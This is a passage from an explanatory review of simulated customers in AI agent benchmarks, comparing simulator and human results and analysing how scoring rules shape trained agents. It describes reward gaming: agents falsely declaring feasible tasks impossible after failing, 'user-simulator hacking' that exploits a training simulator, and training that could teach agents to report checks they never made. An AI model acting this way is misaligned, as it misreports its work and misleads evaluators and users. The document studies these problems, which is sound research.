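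They suggest a stricter comparison of agents that counts only conversations in which the simulated customer made no mistakes. This would remove the customer's errors but could make the test easier, because customers have more chances to make mistakes in long and complicated tasks, so those tasks would be excluded more often. Repeating each flawed conversation until the customer makes no mistakes avoids this problem but requires running more conversations.

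### Remembering what has been tried

Teja and colleagues tested simulated users on long travel plans. Each of their 500 workflows has instructions of about 930 words and needs 11 to 38 booking requests. The user might have to try a hotel on successive days, then trains at successive hours, and switch to a taxi only if every train is full. A taxi's time might also depend on which train the user caught.

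A script decides in advance which requests will succeed, so exactly one sequence of booking requests is correct. The simulated user passes only if the conversation produces every expected request in the right order, with the right details and nothing extra. The assistant made very few mistakes, so the simulated user caused almost every failure. This makes the grading much more reliable than a model's opinion of the conversation.

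A fix called ReUST makes the simulated user write a private note before each message. The note lists the current task, what happened in the previous turn, which options the user has tried, which remain and what to do next. With ReUST, failed workflows fell from 137 to 34 in a test where Qwen3-235B played the user and the assistant replied only that a request had succeeded or failed.

A model judge found 152 cases of goal drift without the notes and 22 with them. Early endings fell from 136 to 34, in line with the drop in failures. Nobody compared the judge's labels with human ones, but the failure counts don't depend on the judge.

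The contents of the note made a large difference:

| What the simulated user had to help it | Workflows completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Its instructions only | 72.6% |
| The instructions repeated in every turn | 64.2% |
| A free-text summary of progress | 80.0% |
| A list of tried and remaining options | 35.0% |
| ReUST's full note | 93.2% |

The plain list did worst because it didn't record whether the last attempt had succeeded. In 252 of the 500 workflows, the simulated user booked a taxi and then went on down the list, asking for the other car models. Repeating the whole goal also made matters worse, so the model had lost its place in the instructions rather than forgotten them.

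ReUST helped only models that could keep the notes accurate. DeepSeek V3.1, the largest of the four, improved from 84.6% to 97.4%, but Qwen3 32B, the smallest, fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. ARGUS also helped the smallest model in its tests less than most of the others, because that model made mistakes when updating the agenda.

How the assistant replied also affected the simulated user. Without the notes, Qwen3-235B completed 62.8% of the workflows when the assistant only named the task that had succeeded or failed. It completed 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the conversation then contained a record of what it had tried. With ReUST, the results for five reply styles ranged from 90.6% to 96.0%.

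A simulated customer may make more mistakes with one agent than with another, so using the same customer for every agent doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. An agent that repeats the details helps a forgetful customer keep to the task, while an equally competent but terse agent may lose points because the customer loses track. Repeating details may also be good service to real people, but a benchmark should not reward it by accident.

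### A reliable customer may not be a realistic one

Fidelity measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, but those instructions may describe an unusual customer. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer should wait for the agent to ask before giving details. Many real callers start with their name and account number, as the simulated John Smith did. They also forget conditions, hang up too soon and say they have restarted a phone when they haven't. A simulator that made none of these mistakes would be easier to score but might resemble real customers less.

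Teja and colleagues note that their workflows only move forward, whereas real people go back and change earlier choices. Jain and Sandhu warn that a highly faithful simulator may still represent some dialects, accessibility needs or hostile customers poorly. Better fidelity makes it safer to attribute a failed run to the agent, but testing whether the agent would do as well with real customers requires studies that put people in the customer's place, such as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

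## Do results with simulated users match results with people?

Two research teams have tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench, with the same customer instructions, tasks, agent and grader as with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) covers a few tasks with people in four countries. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026, later revised) covers every task in the original suite. "Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the move from simulation to the real world.

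### Eighteen shopping tasks, four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first tried different simulators on all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This comparison doesn't show which simulator, if any, gives the result that people would.

To find out, they picked 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was how many times out of five GPT-4o had passed it with another copy of GPT-4o playing the customer. The participants formed nine groups, most with about 40 people. Six groups were American, split by age and by whether they mainly spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

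Each person completed four tasks in a chat window. The researchers told them what the customer wanted and asked them to write as they normally would, but not to invent facts. The researchers had also removed names and personality traits from the tasks, so neither the people nor the model had a character to imitate.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans and 50.0% of those with the simulated customer. The second figure follows from the choice of tasks, which had success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% with the simulator, for an average of 50%. The differences at individual success rates were much larger. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulator runs.

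### A calibration error by hand

An average can hide such differences, so both studies also report a calibration error. It measures how far success with the simulator is from success with people at each level of difficulty. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
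| Medium | 40% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| All | 100% | 54% | 54% | – |

To get the calibration error, multiply each gap by its share of the conversations, ignoring whether the simulator was too high or too low, and add the results:

0.30 × 20 + 0.40 × 15 + 0.30 × 0 = 12 points

The two averages are identical, yet the simulator's results are wrong for the hard and medium tasks. Similarly, the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%, almost the same as with the simulator, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. For all the Americans together, the error was 15.1 points.

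Even a perfect simulator would have some calibration error, because chance differences at each level always add to the error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* compared groups of people with one another and found a calibration error of 8.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the minimum.

The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks also adds to the error. They used the same five runs to assign each task a level and to estimate the simulator's success rate. On some tasks, the simulator will have failed all five runs through bad luck and would do better if the tasks were rerun. If every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, a task with no passes in five runs has an expected success rate of about 14%. On that assumption, the sorting accounts for almost half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks. It explains little of the gap at the 60% level, where the expected rate is 57% and people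 succeeded 39.0% of the time.

### One simulator for everybody

The agent succeeded in 39.4% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 11.2 percentage points less than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded in 33.4% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 52.1% of the others, although that AAVE group included only 22 people. The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong, such as the item or the payment method, in 39.0% of all conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of the others.

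The simulator also represented AAVE speakers less accurately, with a calibration error of 20.3 points. About half of that error follows from the lower success rate, because the error cannot be smaller than the difference between the two average success rates, which is 10.6 points. Because the simulator produces one set of results for everyone, those results cannot match every group if an agent serves some groups worse than others.

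All the AAVE speakers in the study were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white. The study therefore can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other, unmeasured differences between the groups.

The evidence about Indian English is weaker. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and AAVE speakers, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Each group had only about 160 conversations, spread over six levels, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The agent's success rates in the three countries did not differ significantly from one another or from those of the young Americans.

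### All 165 tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* covers all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The 451 participants, who all lived in the United States, played the customers. Three batches of participants each went through every task once, which gave 495 conversations, and then rated the agent in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers and fill in the same kind of survey.

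The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time, and the researchers conclude that simulated customers put agents in an "easy mode". The figure for people is based on 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between it and the highest simulated result is much larger than chance would explain. But 77.8% is the most extreme of 31 results, and simulators usually inflate the success rate by less.

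In the conversations, simulated customers tend to give details early, which might make them easier to serve. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

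Simulated customers also push back less. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead with something else in the meantime. GPT-4o changed its approach like this in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

Simulated users also vary less in style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, while GPT-4o used polite phrases such as "please" and "thanks" about three times as often. Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulated customer in retail conversations was also more polite than people and asked twice as many questions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users outside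 customer service, in coding and writing, and the simulators missed much of the variety in what people did.

Conversations with people also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with a simulated customer and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with the simulated customer and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would learn a lot about the agent's mistakes, but less about how it handles a customer who misunderstands something or skips a step.

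### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* sums up each simulator's resemblance to people in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. The index is the plain average of six parts:

- **Style:** the length, politeness and variety of the customer's messages.
- **Information:** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer asks questions, sounds unsure or challenges the agent.
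- **Reaction:** signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- **Outcome:** 100 minus the calibration error in points.
- **Ratings:** how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

A program measures the first four by counting words and patterns. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's share of very short messages therefore scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. Its share of polite messages, 49.0% against 15.3%, scores about 48.

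The table gives the results for people compared with one another and for six of the 31 simulators. Higher is better in every column except calibration error.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
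| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 33.9 | 62.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but its index was almost 17 points below that of people. Style accounts for much of that difference.

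Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users. OpenAI's models improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, far below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

### A model trained to be the user

UserLM-8B was trained on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Even so, its index of 62.0 was lower than that of most general-purpose models told to act like customers. Its reactions were fairly lifelike, but it put almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and it sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent instead of a customer.

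The three other specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. With all four, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role, rather than to greater realism, and later work supports this explanation. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the conversations with people, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With UserLM as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from that by 39 points, and the customer's share of the blame for failures differed by 54 points.

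WildChat's users were pursuing their own goals, so training on their messages gives a model little practice at following a page of conditions set by someone else. The approach looks more promising for open conversation, where the user has only a broad aim. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that training a writing assistant with a simulator made in much the same way worked better than training it with a chatbot playing the user.

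### Acting like people and failing like people

The index gives its six parts equal weight, which is hard to justify if you want to know how well an agent would do with real customers. Only one part, calibration error, measures that directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, as low as that between groups of people, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 33.9. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo has the higher index, because a difference of 25.8 points in one part changes the average by only 4.3. The style part includes how often the customer uses dashes, which is unlikely to affect whether an agent finds the right order.

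Kantharuban and Mueller tested directly whether more lifelike simulators give more accurate results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as an ordinary simulated customer, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. PPol, which adds invented personas, produced the most human-like behaviour on one of their measures, but the gap in success rate was 34 points. PPol had an advantage on that measure because its designers had tuned it on much the same features. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method reduced the gap to 12 points.

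Predicting the outcome of a single conversation is even harder. Even when the method was given a person's conversation to imitate, its best score for predicting whether that person's run had succeeded was 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

The index can still show how a simulator differs from people, as long as readers look at its individual parts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* itself recommends reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

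### Do the two studies disagree?

The January and March studies seem at first to conflict. *Lost in Simulation* (January) found that the simulator made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks, while *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (March) found that most simulators made the agent look better overall.

The January figures largely resolve this. On the five levels below the hardest, the simulator's average is 60% and the Americans' is about 48%, so the simulator's is 12 points too high. Allowing for the way the researchers sorted the tasks reduces the gap to about nine points. Both studies therefore found that simulated customers were easier for the agent than real people on most tasks. The exception is a group of tasks that the agent never completed with the simulator but sometimes completed with people.

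How much that exception matters depends on how many of the tasks are that hard. The January study deliberately drew a sixth of its tasks from the hardest level. In the full retail set, GPT-4o succeeded about two-thirds of the time, so such tasks are probably rarer there, and probably rarer still for GPT-5.2, a much stronger agent. With fewer of these tasks to lower the average success rate with simulated users, the simulator's overestimates on the other tasks show more clearly.

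This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it. The March study sorts tasks by the agent's average success over all the simulators, which depends much less on luck than five runs do. Breaking down its results by difficulty level would show whether people again did better on the hardest tasks. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the agent, the airline tasks and the choice of participants.

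### Would a better prompt help?

Since researchers know how simulated customers differ from people, they could simply tell them to behave differently. Both teams tried, with mixed results.

Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite phrases only once or twice in a conversation, and the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. When they instead gave the simulated customer a local name and a home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya.

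They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks changed level under the politeness instruction, and take this as a sign of how sensitive difficulty is to the prompt. But many of these changes could be due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, two sets of five runs with the same prompt will give different numbers of passes about 75% of the time.

The March team gave GPT-5 mini a more ambitious prompt on 50 tasks, with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But messages that sounded unsure rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the model showed less emotion. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Correcting one behavior seems to worsen others, so anyone who changes a simulator's prompt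 needs to compare the new version with people again.

### How good a yardstick are the participants?

The participants were also playing a part. They worked from a written brief and were paid to return an air purifier they had never bought. A participant can misread or forget part of a long chain of conditions, whereas a real customer already knows what they want. Such mistakes may explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on the customer, and if so, agents would do better with real customers than with participants. But people who have lost their own money may be angrier, vaguer or more stubborn, which would make them harder to serve. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

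The March study kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had followed the brief and answered the survey carefully. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a researcher considered good enough. Dropping careless participants makes sense if the aim is to see how people perform the task as written. But real customers can be careless too, and removing such conversations probably raised the success rate with people. Simulators might therefore inflate success rates by more than the study suggests.

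People and simulators faced the same tasks, so faults in the tasks affect both. If a wrong answer key makes every run of a task fail, it reduces the measured difference between the success rates with people and with simulators. This could matter for the March study, because the 24 airline tasks with known faults would make up 15% of its 165 tasks.

The participants also often disagreed with the grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The participants may be wrong in these cases, since a customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item. But the agent's 63.6% success rate with people measures how often it satisfied the grader, not how often people thought it had succeeded.

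### Does the order of agents survive?

Developers often care less about an agent's exact success rate than about which of two agents is better. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, the ranking would stay the same, but it can change if they help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A scores 74% with a simulator and agent B scores 70%. If A is bad at asking for details, a simulated customer who volunteers them may add 14 points to A's score but only six to B's. With people, A would then score 60% and B 64%.

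Neither study on τ-bench can show how often this happens, because each had people use only one agent. The revised version of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* adds a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only simulators talked to it. Five simulators kept roughly the same order on the index with this agent, but the index ranks simulators, not agents. Kantharuban and Mueller, who used a single agent on τ²-bench, say that settling the question will take studies in which people use several agents.

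The closest test is *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), though it covers a different kind of work. It ranked nine agents that help people make things such as web apps, games and designs. The reference ranking used about 1,000 real sessions with each agent. A language model labelled each user's messages as accepting, correcting or rejecting the agent's work, and agents that drew fewer complaints ranked higher. The researchers then had six simulators replay 351 other real sessions with the nine agents, and ranked the agents again the same way.

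They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best simulator had a correlation of 0.67, with 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong order. Another simulator, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had a correlation of 0.44, with 26 pairs right and ten wrong. τ²-bench's simulator came fifth of the six on a score that combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them, but it was designed for customer service and may do better there. The same model labelled the messages of the real and simulated users, so any bias it has could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

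A simulator can look realistic and still rank agents in the wrong order. The simulator built on Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely than the one that ranked agents most accurately. Zhou and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or going easy on one agent, to test whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect them. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. All four missed the favouritism, which directly changes the ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed those measures with such faults in mind.

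Studies of chatbots and search engines point the same way:

- Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared simulated users with people in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing. The best simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's, on a different scale from Kendall's.
- Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people to judge four chat models, and had GPT-4o imitate each person. The simulated users recovered the overall order of the models, but they were poor at predicting what any one person would prefer.
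- Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, ranked 12 search systems with a simulator. The Kendall correlation with the official ranking by NIST, the US standards institute, was 0.66, though with so few systems the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. That ranking doesn't come from live users. When the test included two more systems, the simulator put NIST's third-best in tenth place.

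Simulated users thus seem able to separate good systems from bad ones, but they get a noticeable minority of pairs wrong. It is not yet known whether this holds for customer service, but it would be unwise to rely on a simulator to rank agents that are only a point or two apart.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. That set can't be very small if the agents' success rates are close. If two agents succeed with about 64% of people and differ by five points, telling them apart with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 700 conversations with each, or somewhat fewer if both face the same tasks. At the nine or ten minutes per conversation that Seshadri and colleagues planned for, that is more than 100 hours of people's time for each agent.

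## What do these scores teach agents that are trained or chosen on them?

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, prompts and the software around them, and some train agents on a benchmark's tasks. Either way, behaviour that scores well becomes more common. To see what that behaviour is, suppose an agent only maximises its expected score. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that a task is feasible, and *s* its chance of completing the task if it is feasible.

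If only completed tasks count, trying earns *p*·*s* on average and stopping earns nothing. Trying is never worse, however doubtful the task looks. If a correct "this cannot be done" also earns a point, stopping earns 1 − *p* on average, so the agent should stop when

1 − *p* > *p*·*s*.

Put another way, the agent should stop when the chance that the task is impossible exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). That threshold is 50% for an agent that completes every feasible task, about 17% for one that completes 20% of them, and just under 5% for one that completes 5%.

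An agent's inability to do a task therefore counts as a reason to call it impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this by basing the right decision only on whether the task is feasible, so attempting a feasible task is correct even if the agent fails.

If the agent knows only that 8.1% of OSWorld's tasks are infeasible, it should attempt a task whenever *s* is above about 9%, the same threshold as in the comparison with an agent that declines everything. If it has also learned that 10 of the 26 GIMP tasks are infeasible, it should attempt a GIMP task only when *s* is above 62.5%.

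### Calling a failure impossible

The formula is for a single choice made at the start, but in OSWorld an agent can try first and give up later, because only the last action counts.

Suppose an agent completes 60% of the feasible tasks and always detects when it has failed. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, it completes about 203, fails about 136 feasible ones and cannot complete the 30 infeasible ones. It gains 30 points if it ends all 166 unsuccessful runs with FAIL, and none if it ends them with DONE. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to declare a task impossible after every failure, although 82% of those declarations would be false.

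Deducting more than 0.22 points for each false declaration would remove this incentive. The agent would then need another way to report failure, because DONE would also be untrue.

### Charging for damage and for questions

A failed attempt can be worse than no attempt, as when an agent cancels a flight it can't rebook. Let *h* be the average number of points that a benchmark deducts for an unsuccessful attempt. If one failure in ten does damage and the damage costs ten points, *h* is 1. Trying now earns *p*·*s* − (1 − *p*·*s*)·*h*, and the agent should try only when

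*s* > (1 − *p* + *h*) / (*p*·(1 + *h*)).

With OSWorld's share of infeasible tasks, the threshold moves quickly:

| Average deduction for an unsuccessful attempt | Chance of success needed to try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 9 | 99% |

When the deduction exceeds about 10.3 points, the agent should never try, even if it would complete every feasible task. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating customer-service training tasks, deducts points when the agent attempts a change that the policy forbids, rather than for every failure.

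For underspecified tasks, let *g* be the chance that the agent guesses the missing detail correctly and *c* the penalty for asking a question. Guessing scores *g*·*s* on average. If the user always gives the right answer, asking scores *s* − *c*, which is higher when *c* is less than *s*·(1 − *g*).

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time once it has the details, and it has to choose between two equally likely workout notes, it should ask as long as a question deducts less than 0.4 points. With a deduction of 0.05, it should ask unless it is at least 94% sure of its guess. With a deduction of 0.3, it should go ahead if it is at least 63% sure. Adding a one-point penalty for unsuccessful attempts raises that last threshold to 81%, because a wrong guess then loses a point as well as failing to earn one.

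### From a score to a habit

These results assume that the agent's estimates are accurate, the benchmark's labels are correct and the agent knows the scoring rule. Language models don't work through such inequalities before acting, and training doesn't always produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

One reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows now and then. In a common form, the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes runs with above-average rewards more likely and runs with below-average rewards less likely. If all the runs earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the task. Suppose an agent stops on an impossible task in only 1% of runs and gets a point when it does. The chance that it stops at least once in eight runs is 7.7%, so training would rarely reinforce stopping.

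Training can also remove a model's existing caution. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, because the reward did not discourage confident answers. Adding artificial unanswerable maths problems to the training reduced this effect. But in a maths problem the model sees everything at once, whereas an agent has to search for what is missing.

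*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about agents. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 example conversations, then used reinforcement learning on the 165 original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They dropped τ-bench's check for required text because it interfered with learning to use the tools. When the agent should have refused a request, it could therefore earn full reward without explaining anything.

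Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that includes conversations with a missing function or detail. For the largest model, reinforcement learning raised the score on ordinary conversations from 35.0% to 42.0%, but the score changed little when a function was missing (21.0% to 20.0%) or a detail was missing (28.5% to 30.0%). The earlier imitation stage had raised these two scores by 10 and 8.5 points, respectively. Rewarding models for completing tasks made them better at that but had little effect on how well they recognized gaps, although the 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on missing details.

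During the same training, agents also transferred fewer customers to a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to rely less on tools that contribute little. The scoring may also explain the drop, because an agent earns nothing for transferring a customer who needs a change to the database. Fewer transfers are an improvement if the agents had been giving up on requests they could handle, but not if they stopped making transfers that the policy requires. The total number of transfers can't show which happened.

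### Impossible tasks in training data

Many agents learn partly by imitating recorded runs, so it matters whether those runs include impossible tasks. Two recent projects try to keep them out. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia collection of 93,000 computer-use runs. The model that invents each task also lists conditions the task depends on, such as whether the file Q3.xlsx is on the desktop. For part of the collection, the same model then checks the conditions and rejects the task if any fails. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a separate model attempts each new task, which exposes faults that are hard to spot by reading the instruction.

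Jung and colleagues argue that infeasible tasks waste computing time and, worse, teach a model to invent things that aren't there. The second claim is true if the recorded agent pretends to open a missing file. But if the agent looks for the file and reports that it doesn't exist, the recording would teach a model to report missing files.

Benchmark scores give developers little reason to collect such recordings. Training on Nvidia's data raised the OSWorld score of a small model, UI-TARS 7B, from 26.3% to 45.0%. Getting every infeasible task right adds at most 8.1 points to an OSWorld score, and nothing on benchmarks that leave those tasks out.

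Other projects include some impossible instructions in their training data. *Fara-1.5* (2026) pairs instructions with unrelated screenshots, so that the right response is to decline, and uses GPT-5.2 to discard any pair in which the instruction could be carried out. These examples and other safety and instruction-following data together make up 0.1% of the training mix. The mismatched pairs are easier than OSWorld's infeasible tasks, where the right program is open and the requested feature sounds plausible.

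Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, keep runs on infeasible tasks but delete all the intermediate actions, leaving only the agent's reasoning and its final declaration of failure. This removes aimless clicking, but it may also remove the search that justified the conclusion. A model trained on these edited runs could learn to declare tasks impossible without looking, or to describe checks it never made. Xue and colleagues do require the agent to reason from what is on the screen before it ends a run, to keep it from memorising when to stop.

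EvoCUA's main model, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 56.7% on OSWorld, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. An overall score like this can't show whether false infeasibility increased. If training taught an agent to recognise 20 more infeasible tasks but also to abandon 15 feasible ones that it used to complete, its score would still rise by 1.4 points.

### Rewarding good questions

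There is better evidence that training can improve how agents ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent can ask for them through a tool, and a language model replies with either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". With up to three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information at the start and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask.

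Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which earned 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and could earn up to one more point at the end for the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, asked a higher proportion of useful questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved results on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. The reward as described gave no points for completing the task, so the higher completion rate suggests that the questions were useful.

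The reward favors asking when an agent is unsure. Based only on the points for individual questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. In a task with four gaps, each one found also adds a quarter of a point at the end, which lowers that threshold to about 15%. The model still became more selective instead of learning to ask about everything. But every task had something missing, so the results don't show whether the trained model also began asking about complete instructions.

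Other reward designs try to measure how much a question helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate the probability of the correct final answer before and after the user's reply. The reward is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, so a reply that raises the probability from 50% to 90% earns about 0.59, and one that changes nothing earns 0. The scoring model stays fixed during training, so the agent can't alter the measure as it learns.

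*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about missing details in software tasks before the programming began. With its questions, a coding agent reached 88% of the performance it had with full instructions. GPT-5's questions led to the same result, but the small model asked 41% fewer. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar 2025 project that rewrote precise requests as vague ones and trained an agent to ask only when necessary. Giving agents more credit for asking therefore doesn't have to make them ask more often, provided that the reward depends on what their questions achieve.

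### Learning the simulator's habits

An agent trained with a simulated user is also trained on that user's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the ARGUS simulator, warn that rewarding task success alone could lead agents to exploit loopholes in a simulator, because they found that many successes depended on a simulated customer that had broken its instructions. They trained simulators rather than agents, so the warning is a conjecture. Jain and Sandhu similarly point out that when a simulated customer discloses too much, an agent that asks fewer questions earns the same reward. They too note that they didn't measure the effect on trained agents.

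*LOGIGEN* tests the idea by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against a simulated user played by DeepSeek-V3.2, once with very predictable wording and once with more varied wording. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster. But with GPT-4.1 as the user, that agent's score on the retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek stayed high. The agent trained with varied wording held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

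This experiment shows that an agent can become too specialised in one simulator without the training reward revealing it. The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The scores don't establish that mechanism, since the agent may just have grown used to DeepSeek's style and coped badly with another. Comparing what the two users disclosed as training progressed would help distinguish these explanations. It is also unknown whether performance with real people would fall in the same way.

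Testing an agent with the simulator used to train it can therefore inflate its score. *LOGIGEN*'s best model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, close to GPT-5's 80.0%, but the customer was played by DeepSeek-V3.2 in its test and by GPT-4.1 in GPT-5's. Zhao and colleagues trained with GPT-4o and tested with GPT-4.1, which is a somewhat harder test of generalisation, though both models come from OpenAI. Many of their test tasks were also training tasks. On the telecom tasks, which were new to it, their largest model scored 28.3%, up from 24.8% before any of this training.

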